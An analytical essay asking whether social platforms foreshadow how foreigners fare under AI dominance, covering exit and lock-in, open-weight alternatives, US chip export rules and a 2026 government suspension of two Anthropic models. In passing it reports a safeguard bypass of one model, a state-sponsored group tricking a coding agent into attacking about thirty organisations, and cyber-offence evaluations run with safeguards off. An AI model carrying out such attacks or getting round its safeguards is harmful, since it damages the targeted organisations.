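# Social platforms as a precedent for foreigners living under AI dominance: where the comparison holds and where it fails

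## The comparison between social platforms and AI dominance

Social platforms are online services, such as Facebook, YouTube and X, where people publish material and see what others publish. Most global platforms started in the United States, but most of their users live elsewhere. A company in California decided what those users could post, which languages its moderators would cover and what appeared in their feeds. The US Congress had more power over the company than any other legislature.

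Advanced AI may develop a similar geography. A handful of companies make frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. *Silicon Borders*, a Cairo Review essay on AI and global justice, estimates that almost no country besides the United States and China has an AI champion of its own. AI hegemony would mean that one state, or the firms under its law, held a lasting lead and could set terms for people elsewhere. A foreign subject is someone who is not a citizen of that state but whose life is shaped by its AI or platforms, whether or not they ever use them. The home state is the one whose law governs the company. A host state is one where people use the service or feel its effects, but whose law does not reach the company's headquarters.

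It is tempting to read the future of AI off the history of platforms. Written out, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. For two decades, platforms under the law of one country shaped lives in many others.
2. The people in those other countries had no vote over the companies or over the government that could bind them.
3. Neglect, quasi-accountability and regulatory pushback followed.
4. AI hegemony would put foreigners in a similar position.
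5. So foreigners under AI hegemony should expect the same treatment.

Neglect means spending less on the safety and needs of foreign users than their number or exposure to harm warrants, as Facebook did in Myanmar. Quasi-accountability means that a company explains itself to outsiders who can neither punish nor replace it. The best-known example is Meta's Oversight Board, a panel of experts that rules on disputed moderation decisions. Regulatory pushback means that a host state uses laws, fines, blocking or its own purchasing to change what a foreign company does.

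This is an inference from a single case, and it depends mostly on two ambiguous words. "Followed", in premise 3, might mean only that these things came later, or that distance and the lack of a vote caused them. If Facebook neglected Burmese speakers because advertisers paid little to reach them, then the lack of a vote was at most part of the cause, and what to expect from AI depends on how AI companies earn their money. "Similar", in premise 4, is also vague. Foreigners would lack a vote in both cases, but the cases may differ in nearly everything else, including whether foreigners can leave and whether anyone can shut them out.

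### What scholars have compared so far

Several scholars have drawn lessons for AI from social media, though mostly to answer other questions. Napoli and Adi (2025), in *On moving fast and breaking things.. again*, look for mistakes in platform governance that are relevant to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or images on request. They find that policymakers were guided by the goal of promoting innovation, expected too much of self-regulation, and had no dedicated regulator. These lessons are useful to people whose own government can set up a regulator with power over the companies. A Nigerian Facebook user could agree with all of them and still have nobody to petition, because a new agency in Washington would answer to Congress and one in Abuja would have no reach over the company's headquarters.

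Appel (2024), in *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation*, compares chatbots such as ChatGPT with platforms such as Facebook on 21 features, adapted from Herbert Clark's list for face-to-face conversation. They match on twelve. For example, both record what users do, adapt to them, moderate content and hide how the algorithm decides. Among the nine differences, a chatbot is itself the conversation partner, whereas a platform connects people to one another, and a chatbot's moderation happens before the user sees anything, often without the user noticing. Appel concludes that, for regulation, most of these are differences of degree. That seems reasonable for content moderation, which is her subject, but would be much harder to defend for chip exports.

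One of Appel's four recommendations does concern people abroad, and she keeps it in *Position* (Appel, 2025), the version for the International Conference on Machine Learning. She observes that AI start-ups are even more US-centric than social media companies. If they under-invest in other languages, many users will get a worse product, and the technology could promote violence in conflict regions. She recommends local offices and international hiring. This treats foreigners as customers whom a company should serve better, but gives them no way to make it do so.

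Abiri (2024), in *Generative AI as Digital Media*, also treats AI as a form of media, but he worries that people will retreat into echo chambers once a machine can tailor the truth to each of them. He wants regulation to produce media institutions that deserve the public's trust. This kind of comparison covers a chatbot that gives bad answers in Amharic reasonably well, but not an order from the home state to stop serving Ethiopia altogether.

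### Three forms of AI hegemony

AI dominance could mean that one state's firms dominate the market, that the state controls who gets access, or that it is decisively stronger than others economically or militarily. Social platforms are a close precedent only for the first.

People abroad would then depend on the leading firms because nothing else is as good or as cheap. A Cairo Review essay attributes this to costs. The training run for GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, cost about $40 million, or over $100 million with research and staff, and the essay expects such costs to pass $1 billion by 2027. Answering one more request costs almost nothing, so average cost falls as volume grows, which favours firms that are already large. According to the essay, Nvidia held about 80% of the market for training chips, and three American companies held roughly 65% of the market for cloud services that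 host AI. Open-weight models are a counterweight, because anyone can download their trained parameters and run them without the developer's continuing permission. The essay expects competition to survive among smaller models and decline among the most advanced ones. Still, the leading firms behave much as Facebook did, as private companies that want customers everywhere.

Access control, by contrast, aims to restrict foreigners' use of AI. The United States has restricted exports of high-end AI chips to China since October 2022. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion rule, which the Trump administration rescinded, would have limited chip exports to all but 18 countries and required licences for some frontier models. The Cairo Review describes the API, the connection through which customers send requests to a model on a provider's machines, as the most effective chokepoint. Smugglers can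 move chips, and no one can recall them, but a provider can end API access. A relevant example is the June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic. Platforms offer little precedent for this, because governments that blocked Facebook usually blocked it for their own people.

Decisive superiority in AI would affect even people who are not customers of any AI company. *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (Srivastava and Bullock, 2024) sorts the uses of AI by domain (violence, markets and rights) and by the kind of power they give. Instrumental power acts on others directly, as autonomous weapons can. Structural power comes from position, such as the American hold on semiconductors. Discursive power influences what people want and believe, as personalised propaganda does. Platforms had considerable discursive power and a strong market position,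 but no weapons. People living under another state's military superiority cannot escape it by closing an account.

A single service can combine all three forms. Srivastava and Bullock doubt that technology companies will replace states and expect public and private power to become entangled through both cooperation and conflict. Starlink, the satellite network of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, is an example. Ukraine's army came to depend on it, and Musk remarked that the whole front line would collapse if he turned it off. The Cairo Review cites reports that the American government used this dependence as leverage in negotiations. A commercial lead had become a means of access control, with military consequences, without any new invention.

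### Who can claim a say

Under Premise 2, the lack of a vote counts as a grievance, which needs some defence. Canadians have no vote in American elections either, and few of them think this is unjust. Political theorists, following Frederick Whelan, call the underlying difficulty the boundary problem. Democracy is rule by the people, but the people cannot vote on who belongs to the people, because someone would first have to decide who may take part in that vote, and the same question would arise about who may make that decision.

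According to the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The political philosopher Robert Goodin is its best-known defender, in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* and again in *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination*, a chapter of Fung and Gray (2024). In the chapter he argues that electorates came to follow borders because neighbours used to be the people who most affected one another. He imagines Japan just before Commodore Perry's arrival as a nearly pure case, where the government neither affected nor bound anyone outside the country. Once states and firms can act at a distance, where people live is a poor guide to who affects whom.

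It is hard to limit whom the all-affected principle includes. Whom a decision affects depends on which decision is made, and that depends on who takes part, so a consistent version seems to have to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts this reading as the only coherent one but objects that the principle can then no longer draw any boundary. Mark Warren, in the volume by Fung and Gray, tries to limit the principle by counting only essential interests, those in developing one's abilities and governing one's own life, and by giving people a stronger claim to a say when they have more at stake. He also counts protest, legal standing, advocacy groups and the ability to leave as forms of influence besides voting, which makes it easier to see what a foreigner might sensibly ask of a company.

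The all-subjected principle is narrower and gives a say only to those whom power coerces. *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (Abizadeh 2008) applies it to immigration in two steps. First, democracy requires a state to justify its coercion to everyone it coerces. Second, border controls coerce foreigners as well as citizens, through fences, detention and deportation. On this argument, the state owes foreigners a justification too, through a process in which they take part. *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders* contests both steps, including the claim that border laws coerce all foreigners.

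In a case from Goodin's chapter, a rich state dumps its farm surpluses on a foreign market and ruins the farmers there. The all-affected principle implies that the farmers should have had a say in the policy, but the all-subjected principle gives them no claim, because no law of that state commands them to do anything. Goodin has since come to think that the all-subjected principle cannot stand alone, and Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, suggest treating it as part of the all-affected principle.

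Much of what AI hegemony would do to foreigners resembles the dumped grain. An order that tells a provider (a company that develops and sells access to AI models) to drop its customers in some country binds the provider. The customers lose something, but nobody has commanded them. The Cairo Review nonetheless calls such restrictions coercive because powerful actors control access to AI infrastructure unilaterally. It adds that the restrictions fail to treat all people with equal respect once the effects are severe enough. That condition seems to introduce the all-affected principle without acknowledging it. The case for coercion is clearer when the cut-off is conditional. "Change your law or lose the service" is meant to keep someone from choosing an option, which is close to how Abizadeh defines a threat.

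### Domination and harm

A foreigner may have a complaint even when nothing bad has happened. The philosopher Philip Pettit has argued since the 1990s that people are dominated, and therefore unfree, when someone else can interfere with them at will and with impunity, even if that power is never used. His standard example is the slave of a kindly master. The slave may go unharmed for a lifetime but is still unfree, because good treatment depends on the master's mood. Abizadeh makes a similar point about coercion, writing that it compromises the autonomy even of slaves whose masters leave them plenty of worthwhile options. According to the Cairo Review, the power over API access likewise lies in the potential to shut it down.

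Showing domination takes different evidence from showing harm. The case against platforms rests mostly on harm to people in places where a company did too little. An AI provider that served Kenya well for twenty years would add no evidence of that kind, but by then Kenyan hospitals might run on a service that people outside the country could switch off. A remedy for domination can also increase harm. A country that moves its hospitals to a weaker open-weight model may be less dominated but get worse diagnoses.

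The condition of impunity narrows this account of domination, which would otherwise cover any state with an army large enough to interfere with its neighbours. A power that would suffer heavily for interfering, because the other side can retaliate or a court can stop it, dominates less than one that could interfere without consequence. A host state's ability to retaliate therefore matters even in years when it has no cause to use it.

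### Comparing mechanisms

The 12 matches out of 21 in Appel's table are weak evidence that an outcome seen on social platforms will recur with AI, because any one of the nine differences could be the feature that produced it on platforms. A better test is to identify the mechanism behind the outcome, then ask whether it is present in AI and whether it is stronger, weaker or reversed there.

People stayed on platforms they had come to distrust largely because of the network effect, by which a service becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. A shopkeeper who left Facebook would lose her connections there to her cousins and her customers. Appel lists connection between users as a feature of social media that generative AI lacks, and people can change chatbots without losing contacts. The Cairo Review describes a different network effect in AI, in which more users supply more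 data and so improve the model. This attracts people to the leading provider, but they don't have to give up their contacts when they leave. The network effect is therefore a weaker reason to stay with an AI provider than with a social platform. Foreigners could still find themselves stuck with one provider, but that prediction would have to rest on something else, perhaps on fixed costs so high that there is no rival worth switching to.

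## Leaving a service and finding another

People who have no vote over a company, and no court that can reach it, may still be able to take their money elsewhere. The economist Albert Hirschman called this "exit" in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a term that also covers members leaving an organisation. He contrasted it with "voice", which means staying and complaining. Exit suits foreigners rather well because a firm loses the same revenue whether or not the departing customer speaks English.

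Hirschman started by asking why the Nigerian railways ran badly even though lorries competed with them for freight. Public money covered the railways' losses, so losing customers hardly hurt them, and the shippers who would have complained most effectively had already switched to lorries. When some customers leave, the rest can therefore end up worse off. If large European firms buy their own machines and stop renting American AI, a Kenyan hospital that cannot afford to do the same loses the other customers whose complaints the provider was most likely to heed.

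### Exit as protection from power

The political theorist Robert Taylor argues in *Exit Left* (2017) that the ability to leave also limits domination. An employer cannot bully a worker with impunity if she could quickly move to an equally good job. Even if she never resigns, the employer knows that she could. Taylor accepts that leaving is often expensive and wants public policy to help people afford it.

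An old objection is that exit helps only those who have somewhere to go. Karl Marx wrote in *Wage Labour and Capital* that a worker can leave any particular employer but cannot leave employers as a class, because he lives by selling his labour. Leaving helped Taylor's worker only because a good job was waiting for her. The right to close an account likewise does little for someone who needs the service and can't get it elsewhere.

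How hard it is to leave a service also depends on who is leaving. A person can delete an app in a minute, but a firm has to rewrite software, retrain staff and wait for a contract to end. A state can stop buying a service itself, or ban it for everyone, including people who would rather keep it. When India banned the Chinese platform TikTok in 2020, millions of people lost access at once, and many of them moved to Instagram and YouTube, which are also foreign.

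People who manage to leave a service may still be affected by it. Hirschman's example was a parent who moves a child from a public school to a private one, but whose family still has to live among people the public school educated. Similarly, someone who deletes Facebook still has neighbours who believe the rumours they read there.

### Why people stayed on platforms

Leaving a social platform meant leaving friends behind, because of the network effect. Leaving would have been much easier if everyone had gone together, but nobody could arrange that.

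Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured the difference in money. Between July and September 2023 they surveyed more than 1,000 students at American colleges and asked them to value three ways of deactivating TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. Real money was at stake, and in this kind of experiment people who ask for more than they want risk missing a payment they would have accepted.

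The researchers first asked students how much they would want to be paid to leave a platform while everyone else stayed. Active users asked for an average of $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. The researchers then asked how much students would want if all the other participants at their university were also offered money to leave, and the averages fell to $39 and $37. The last question was about deactivating every participant's account, including the student's own. The researchers promised to do this if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at that university. The average user would have paid $24 to have it done for TikTok and $6 for Instagram. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to pay something.

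A student can consistently want $55 to give up TikTok and also be willing to pay $24 to have it gone for everyone, because the two sums measure different things. Let u(1, X) be what she gets from using the platform when a share X of other people use it, and u(0, X) what she gets from staying off it. The first question measures u(1, X) − u(0, X), the benefit of being on TikTok rather than off it while everyone else stays on. The last question measures u(1, X) − u(0, 0), where u(0, 0) is life without TikTok for anyone. Economists usually assume that non-users are unaffected by how many others use a product, so that u(0, X) is zero whatever X is. If that were true, the two answers would match, but they differ by $79 for TikTok and $53 for Instagram, which is roughly what a student loses by being the one left out for four weeks. The estimate is probably low, since the joint deactivation would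 have removed only the participating students from the platform.

Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. Many students would prefer that the platform did not exist, but they use it because staying off while others are on it would be worse. Asked why they stayed, users who felt this way most often cited the fear of missing out.

To check that students weren't just expressing a dislike of technology companies, the researchers repeated the experiment with map apps. The average student still wanted a substantial payment in exchange for everyone losing them. The sample is a bigger worry. All the participants were students in the United States, women were over-represented, and only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to join the deactivation study. A shopkeeper in Manila who takes her orders through Facebook might demand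 far more than $55 to leave and not want it to disappear. The experiment is good evidence that such traps exist, but much weaker evidence of how many foreigners were in one.

Threatening to leave is pointless for a user in a trap like this, because the platform's owners know that a user who leaves alone is the one hurt most. A government that can move everybody at once is in a much stronger position.

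### Changing AI providers

A student who switches from ChatGPT to Claude doesn't lose contact with anyone. Switching can be almost as simple for a programmer, because many providers' APIs accept requests in nearly the same format, so it may only require editing a few lines of code.

AI can still create a trap like the one Bursztyn and colleagues describe, but a looser one. If most translators in Lisbon start using AI and halve their prices, a translator who refuses to use it is worse off than if nobody had it, and she may take it up while wishing it had never been invented. But any decent model will do, so although competition pushes her to use AI, she can still choose among providers.

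Lock-in may tie a customer to one provider. This happens when changing takes so much money or work that customers stay even when a rival offers something better. An insurer in Nairobi that uses an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks using the company's files and tools, may have written pages of instructions to suit one model's quirks, tested the model on a few thousand old claims and connected it to the claims database. Its staff may have learned which answers to double-check. A rival model may be just as accurate on average but make its mistakes on different claims, so the insurer would have to redo much of this work. The insurer's documents may also sit in the provider's cloud, under a contract that gives a discount for staying several years.

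Large technology companies can make switching even harder. A firm that already owns a cloud business can reserve scarce processors for itself, give developers cloud credits and build its own model into software that customers already use, according to Marciniak (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*. He notes that European competition authorities have identified switching costs as a possible source of lock-in. Their caution seems right, since there are few good measurements of how hard it is for firms to change AI providers. At least some evidence suggests that firms cannot switch immediately. When Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026, businesses that had built them into their work stopped mid-task, according to Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) in *Sovereign by necessity?*.

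However, a company can overcome these difficulties by itself. The Nairobi insurer doesn't need its customers and competitors to switch at the same time, as a Facebook user would need friends and relatives to. It can also prepare by keeping its documents on its own machines and testing a second model every few months. For paying customers of AI, the comparison with social platforms therefore makes leaving look harder than it is, as long as there is another provider worth moving to.

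### The alternatives in 2026

The easiest replacement for an American model is another American model. A user unhappy with OpenAI can switch to Google, Anthropic or xAI, and competition gives each company a reason to keep prices down and perhaps to improve its support for languages such as Swahili. Switching among them does not protect the user from the American government, which has authority over all four. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have agreed to let the government approve who may buy their most advanced systems.

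Mistral, a company in Paris, operates under French and European law and publishes many of its models as open weights. It comes closest to freeing European customers from dependence on the two dominant states. But when Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) chose two open-weight models to test as the most likely to lead on cyber security, both were Chinese. Mistral also buys its chips from Nvidia, an American company.

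The serious alternatives to the best American models are Chinese, and many of them are open-weight. How far open-weight models trail closed ones depends on the measure. The research organisation Epoch AI, which combines many tests into a single index of capability, estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average. The gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a narrower test of visual reasoning, which uses photographs of IKEA furniture during assembly.

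Public tests may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared results on public and private tests and concluded that public tests understate the open models' lag by almost half. Its data are rough, however, and private tests may underrate open models. People who run private tests often use open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and poor hosting may lower the scores.

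The most careful comparison of open and closed models is in cyber security. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matches an open model with the closed model that performed about as well, then counts the months between their releases. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released that February. On longer simulated attacks, it matched only Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Overall, the lag was four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. AISI warns against applying these figures outside cyber security.

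Even if open models trail closed ones by only a few months, ability can jump sharply in that time. In April 2026, between the releases of Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, two closed models made some of the biggest advances in cyber capability that AISI had recorded. AISI does not predict whether open models will repeat them on the same schedule.

Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was an early test. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports what the British institute and its American counterpart found in two tests that July. In the first, models tried to write programs that exploit 41 known flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. It never gained the ability to run any code on the target machine, the most serious result, which the best models achieved for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The second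 test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the leading American models to step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models finished it six and seven times.

These results are preliminary and concern only cyber security. The evaluators had also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their maximum capability. A customer in Jakarta gets those models with the safeguards on, and they may refuse such work, so the practical gap for that customer could be smaller.

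Whether this matters depends on the job. A ministry that summarises letters from citizens would hardly notice if its model were four months older than the newest one, but a bank under attack from someone with the newest model might.

### What open weights do and do not provide

Moonshot later released Kimi K3's weights under its own licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. AISI says open weights let users keep their data private, adapt the model to their own tasks and pay only for the computing. The developer also can't change or withdraw copies that users already have, so a clinic in Accra that runs its own copy keeps it even if Moonshot goes bankrupt or the Chinese government bans further releases. This protects the clinic from interference better than any contract with an American provider does.

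Running the copy is harder than downloading it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a trained model. Even compressed to half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory. A common server with eight Nvidia H100 chips has 640 gigabytes, so the clinic would need three of them just to load the model. The clinic would probably choose a smaller model or rent space from a hosting company.

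Renting is often cheap. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack costs $46 to run with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro, against about $85 with Opus 4.6. But a hosting company can also end the service, by its own choice or on a government's orders. The clinic could still take the same model to another host, whereas a customer of a closed model has to start again with a different one.

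Downloaded models also go out of date. The clinic's model will have no information about a medicine approved in 2028 unless somebody adds it, and the clinic will get a better version only if the developer keeps publishing. Woodward and Rogoyski note that China could restrict its firms' future models, for example after someone uses a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. A country that treats open weights as insurance against the United States therefore keeps the model it has downloaded but still depends on China for newer ones.

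### Chips and the two countries that control them

Every alternative so far runs on advanced chips. A few companies, led by Nvidia, supply them, though American chip designers rely on manufacturers and toolmakers abroad. Woodward and Rogoyski, citing the Center for a New American Security, say the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems.

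States have escaped this kind of dependence before by building their own systems. The United States degraded the civilian signal of GPS, its satellite navigation system, until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe built Galileo, China built BeiDou and Russia revived GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski stress that the mere possibility of denial was enough to prompt this, even among allies. Europe paid for Galileo while GPS was working well, which supports the idea that states object to domination as well as harm.

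It would be harder to repeat this with AI. The accuracy required of a navigation system does not double every year, whereas the cost of training leading AI models has grown by a factor of two to three and a half annually. At that rate, the cost would rise 32- to 525-fold in five years. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that most states can hope to control how they run AI, where their data goes and what rules apply, but cannot train models at the leaders' pace.

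Foreigners may need American permission even to run AI at home. On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Department of Commerce that administers export controls, released a rule on chips. Export controls require permission before goods, software or technology reach foreign people or places. The United States already barred Chinese companies from buying its best AI chips, but they could rent them. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent could legally use chips in South-east Asian data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*. BIS (2026) describes the new rule as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

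The main provision applies worldwide. A seller needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the maximum output of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. Splitting the work among linked data centres does not avoid the licence requirement. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the provision also covers a customer elsewhere that trains models for a Chinese company. The rule took effect on 19 November, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that data centres already serving such companies on a significant scale had 90 days to get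 a licence.

The control can even restrict what owners do with chips they have already bought. A Malaysian data centre that buys chips to serve local banks needs American authorisation if it later rents them to a Chinese firm above the limit (National Law Review, 2026).

A separate provision generally requires a licence for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese company will use them. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the stated reason, a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, which means that chips sold to one buyer end up with another who could not have bought them legally. BIS decides case by case, considering American national security and foreign policy as well as the country's export controls and cooperation on enforcement. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries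 after consulting other officials. Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports.

That exemption affects customers who want to leave an American provider. Ramkishen Rajan, a professor at the National University of Singapore, observed in The Business Times' *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge* that two companies in the same building could face quite different rules because of where their headquarters are. Singtel, the Singaporean telecoms company, runs what it calls "a sovereign AI platform that serves Singapore only", mostly for public bodies and research agencies. It now has to seek American licences for new chips, while an American cloud company operating in Singapore may not have to. A Singaporean agency that moves to a local supplier to depend less on the United States would therefore still rely on a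 company that needs American permission to grow.

Designing chips domestically might not solve the problem either. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also requires manufacturers to get a licence before transferring certain advanced chips to anyone if the chips' designer is neither approved nor authorised. Designers from many countries, including Israel, cannot qualify as authorised and need separate approval.

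So far the practical damage looks modest. Singtel had already installed chips for 4 of its platform's planned 6 megawatts and expected little effect. Malaysia has more to lose, but The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports that CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated a worst-case loss of 0.19 percentage points of economic growth in 2027. The US can still approve exports under the licence requirement, and its concern about smuggling has some basis, since Malaysia and Singapore were both investigating suspected violations.

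Still, neither Malaysia nor Singapore helped make the rule, and both began adjusting to it at once. Malaysia's second finance minister said, "We will comply," and Singapore's government said it was exploring ways to give local companies trusted access. Malaysia is planning a law that makes data centres declare their AI processors. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that this duty will apply only to processors subject to American export controls. Its scope will therefore change when Washington changes its list.

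### Whether two dominant states offer an exit

A country unhappy with the United States can turn to China, or vice versa. States have benefited from such rivalries before. In 1956 the United States withdrew its offer to help finance Egypt's Aswan High Dam. The Soviet Union later lent the money and sent engineers, so Egypt got the dam but became newly dependent on Moscow.

Marx's worker could choose among employers, and Egypt could choose between superpowers. Such a choice is useful because a rival may offer better terms, but it protects only against demands that one side makes and the other does not. If the United States wants Brazil to drop a tax on digital services and China doesn't care, Brazil can threaten to buy Chinese models. But if Brazil wants to inspect the training data of every model used in its courts and developers in both countries refuse, threatening to switch won't help.

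The threat to leave is also weaker if one supplier can punish a customer for going to the other. The November rule comes close to this for data centres, which may have to give up large Chinese customers to keep receiving American chips. The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond by restricting imports or blacklisting companies. But the rule concerns Chinese companies' use of American chips, and does not stop a Brazilian hospital from running a Chinese model. It also formally repealed the Biden administration's never-enforced controls on exporting the weights of advanced American models.

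Chinese open weights give a country a better choice than Egypt had. Soviet engineers could go home, but nobody can take back a model that is already on a hospital's own servers. The country therefore escapes both powers' control over access for work that the current model does well, at least until the servers need replacing. It must still choose between the two powers when it needs the newest models, and choose again with every generation.

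### A country that bans foreign AI

If a country of ten million people banned all foreign AI, including open-weight models, and everyone obeyed, it would also lose foreign search engines, map services and social media feeds, because they all use AI. In return, no foreign provider could switch off the country's hospitals, and nobody's medical questions would end up on a server in Virginia or Hangzhou. The country could try to train its own models, but it would need chips, and if it were Malaysia or Brazil, it would have to ask the United States for a licence to buy them.

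AI would still affect the people who live there. Their factories would compete with foreign factories that use it. When they applied for a visa or a loan abroad, a foreign model might process the application. Some of the software they imported would contain AI-written code, and customs officers could not tell which. A data breach like the one at Australia's Medicare can harm people who have never used a chatbot.

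Social platforms are a small precedent for this. An earlier version of *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* reported that students without an account would have paid $67 to have others leave TikTok and $39 to have them leave Instagram. Both amounts are higher than the later version reported for the average user. These students had already left or had never joined, but other people's use bothered them. A national ban on foreign AI has the same limit as staying off a platform, since people outside the country can carry on using the AI.

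The ban could make a cyber attack worse. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a campaign, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a state-sponsored group tricked the company's coding agent into attacking about thirty organisations and doing most of the work itself. An organisation's own AI policy would not have stopped the group from targeting it. The defenders of this country's power grid would face the same kind of attacker, and the ban would stop them from using foreign AI to find flaws before the attacker does.

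## When the home state cuts foreigners off

Denial of access here means that a home state keeps foreigners from using a service the provider would otherwise offer them, for example by ordering the provider to stop serving them. It differs from a country's own ban on foreign AI, which a later government of that country can reverse. Platform critics rarely had to consider denial of access, because hardly anyone in Washington wanted to keep people in countries like Brazil off Facebook. The critics mostly complained that companies signed up foreigners without giving them a voice.

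To a user, being cut off by the home state looks much like losing a service in other ways. In an outage, the provider wants the service back as much as the customer does. A company that withdraws a service from a country for its own reasons, as Meta did when it removed news from Facebook in Canada in 2023 to avoid paying publishers, may restore it if offered better terms. If a host state bans a service, as India did with TikTok, citizens who object can go to court or vote against the government. When the home state denies access, the provider wants to sell and the customer wants to buy, but the decision lies with a government that the customer cannot vote out. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that companies' plans for losing a supplier had not allowed for a legal prohibition, which the supplier cannot repair.

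Staff of the International Criminal Court had already lost digital services under American sanctions, but those sanctions named particular people. The order that Anthropic received in June 2026 applied to almost everyone who is not American.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyber attacks. Mythos 5 had fewer. Only selected partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cyber security, could use it. Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* reports that about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries had access, in fields such as energy, water and health.

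At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. The same day, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was shutting off both models for all customers. Its older models stayed available.

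The Commerce Department restored access in stages. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a second letter, dated 26 June, that exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies could then use Mythos 5. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

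Lutnick attached conditions. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic also promised to let officials test its most capable models before release.

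Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported bypass more than 99% of the time but also stops harmless programming requests more often. A programmer in Jakarta therefore got back a slightly different Fable 5, on terms that Anthropic and a department in Washington had agreed. Lutnick wrote on X that the two sides had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

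On 1 July only selected American organisations had Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Anthropic said it was coordinating with the government to extend access to the other partners, at home and abroad. Export controls no longer required the delay, but a French hospital in the programme would still have been without the model, apparently because Anthropic would not proceed without the government's agreement.

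### The government's reasons and the company's

The directive followed a report from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power, whose researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the government's account from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said that a partner both sides trusted had demonstrated the bypass, and that officials asked Anthropic to fix it or take the model down, but Anthropic refused. He also said the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable, and he accused the company of putting its consumer product before safety.

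A senior White House official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. More broadly, the administration feared that military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and elsewhere would misuse models like Anthropic's. CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the capabilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons.

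This account deserves some weight. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 is the same model behind safeguards. If the safeguards had failed broadly, anyone with an account would have had that ability, and even a few days' delay could have been serious. Mayer Brown doubts much of the legal reasoning but thinks the finding of risk has a factual basis in the public record. Amazon, as an investor, had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

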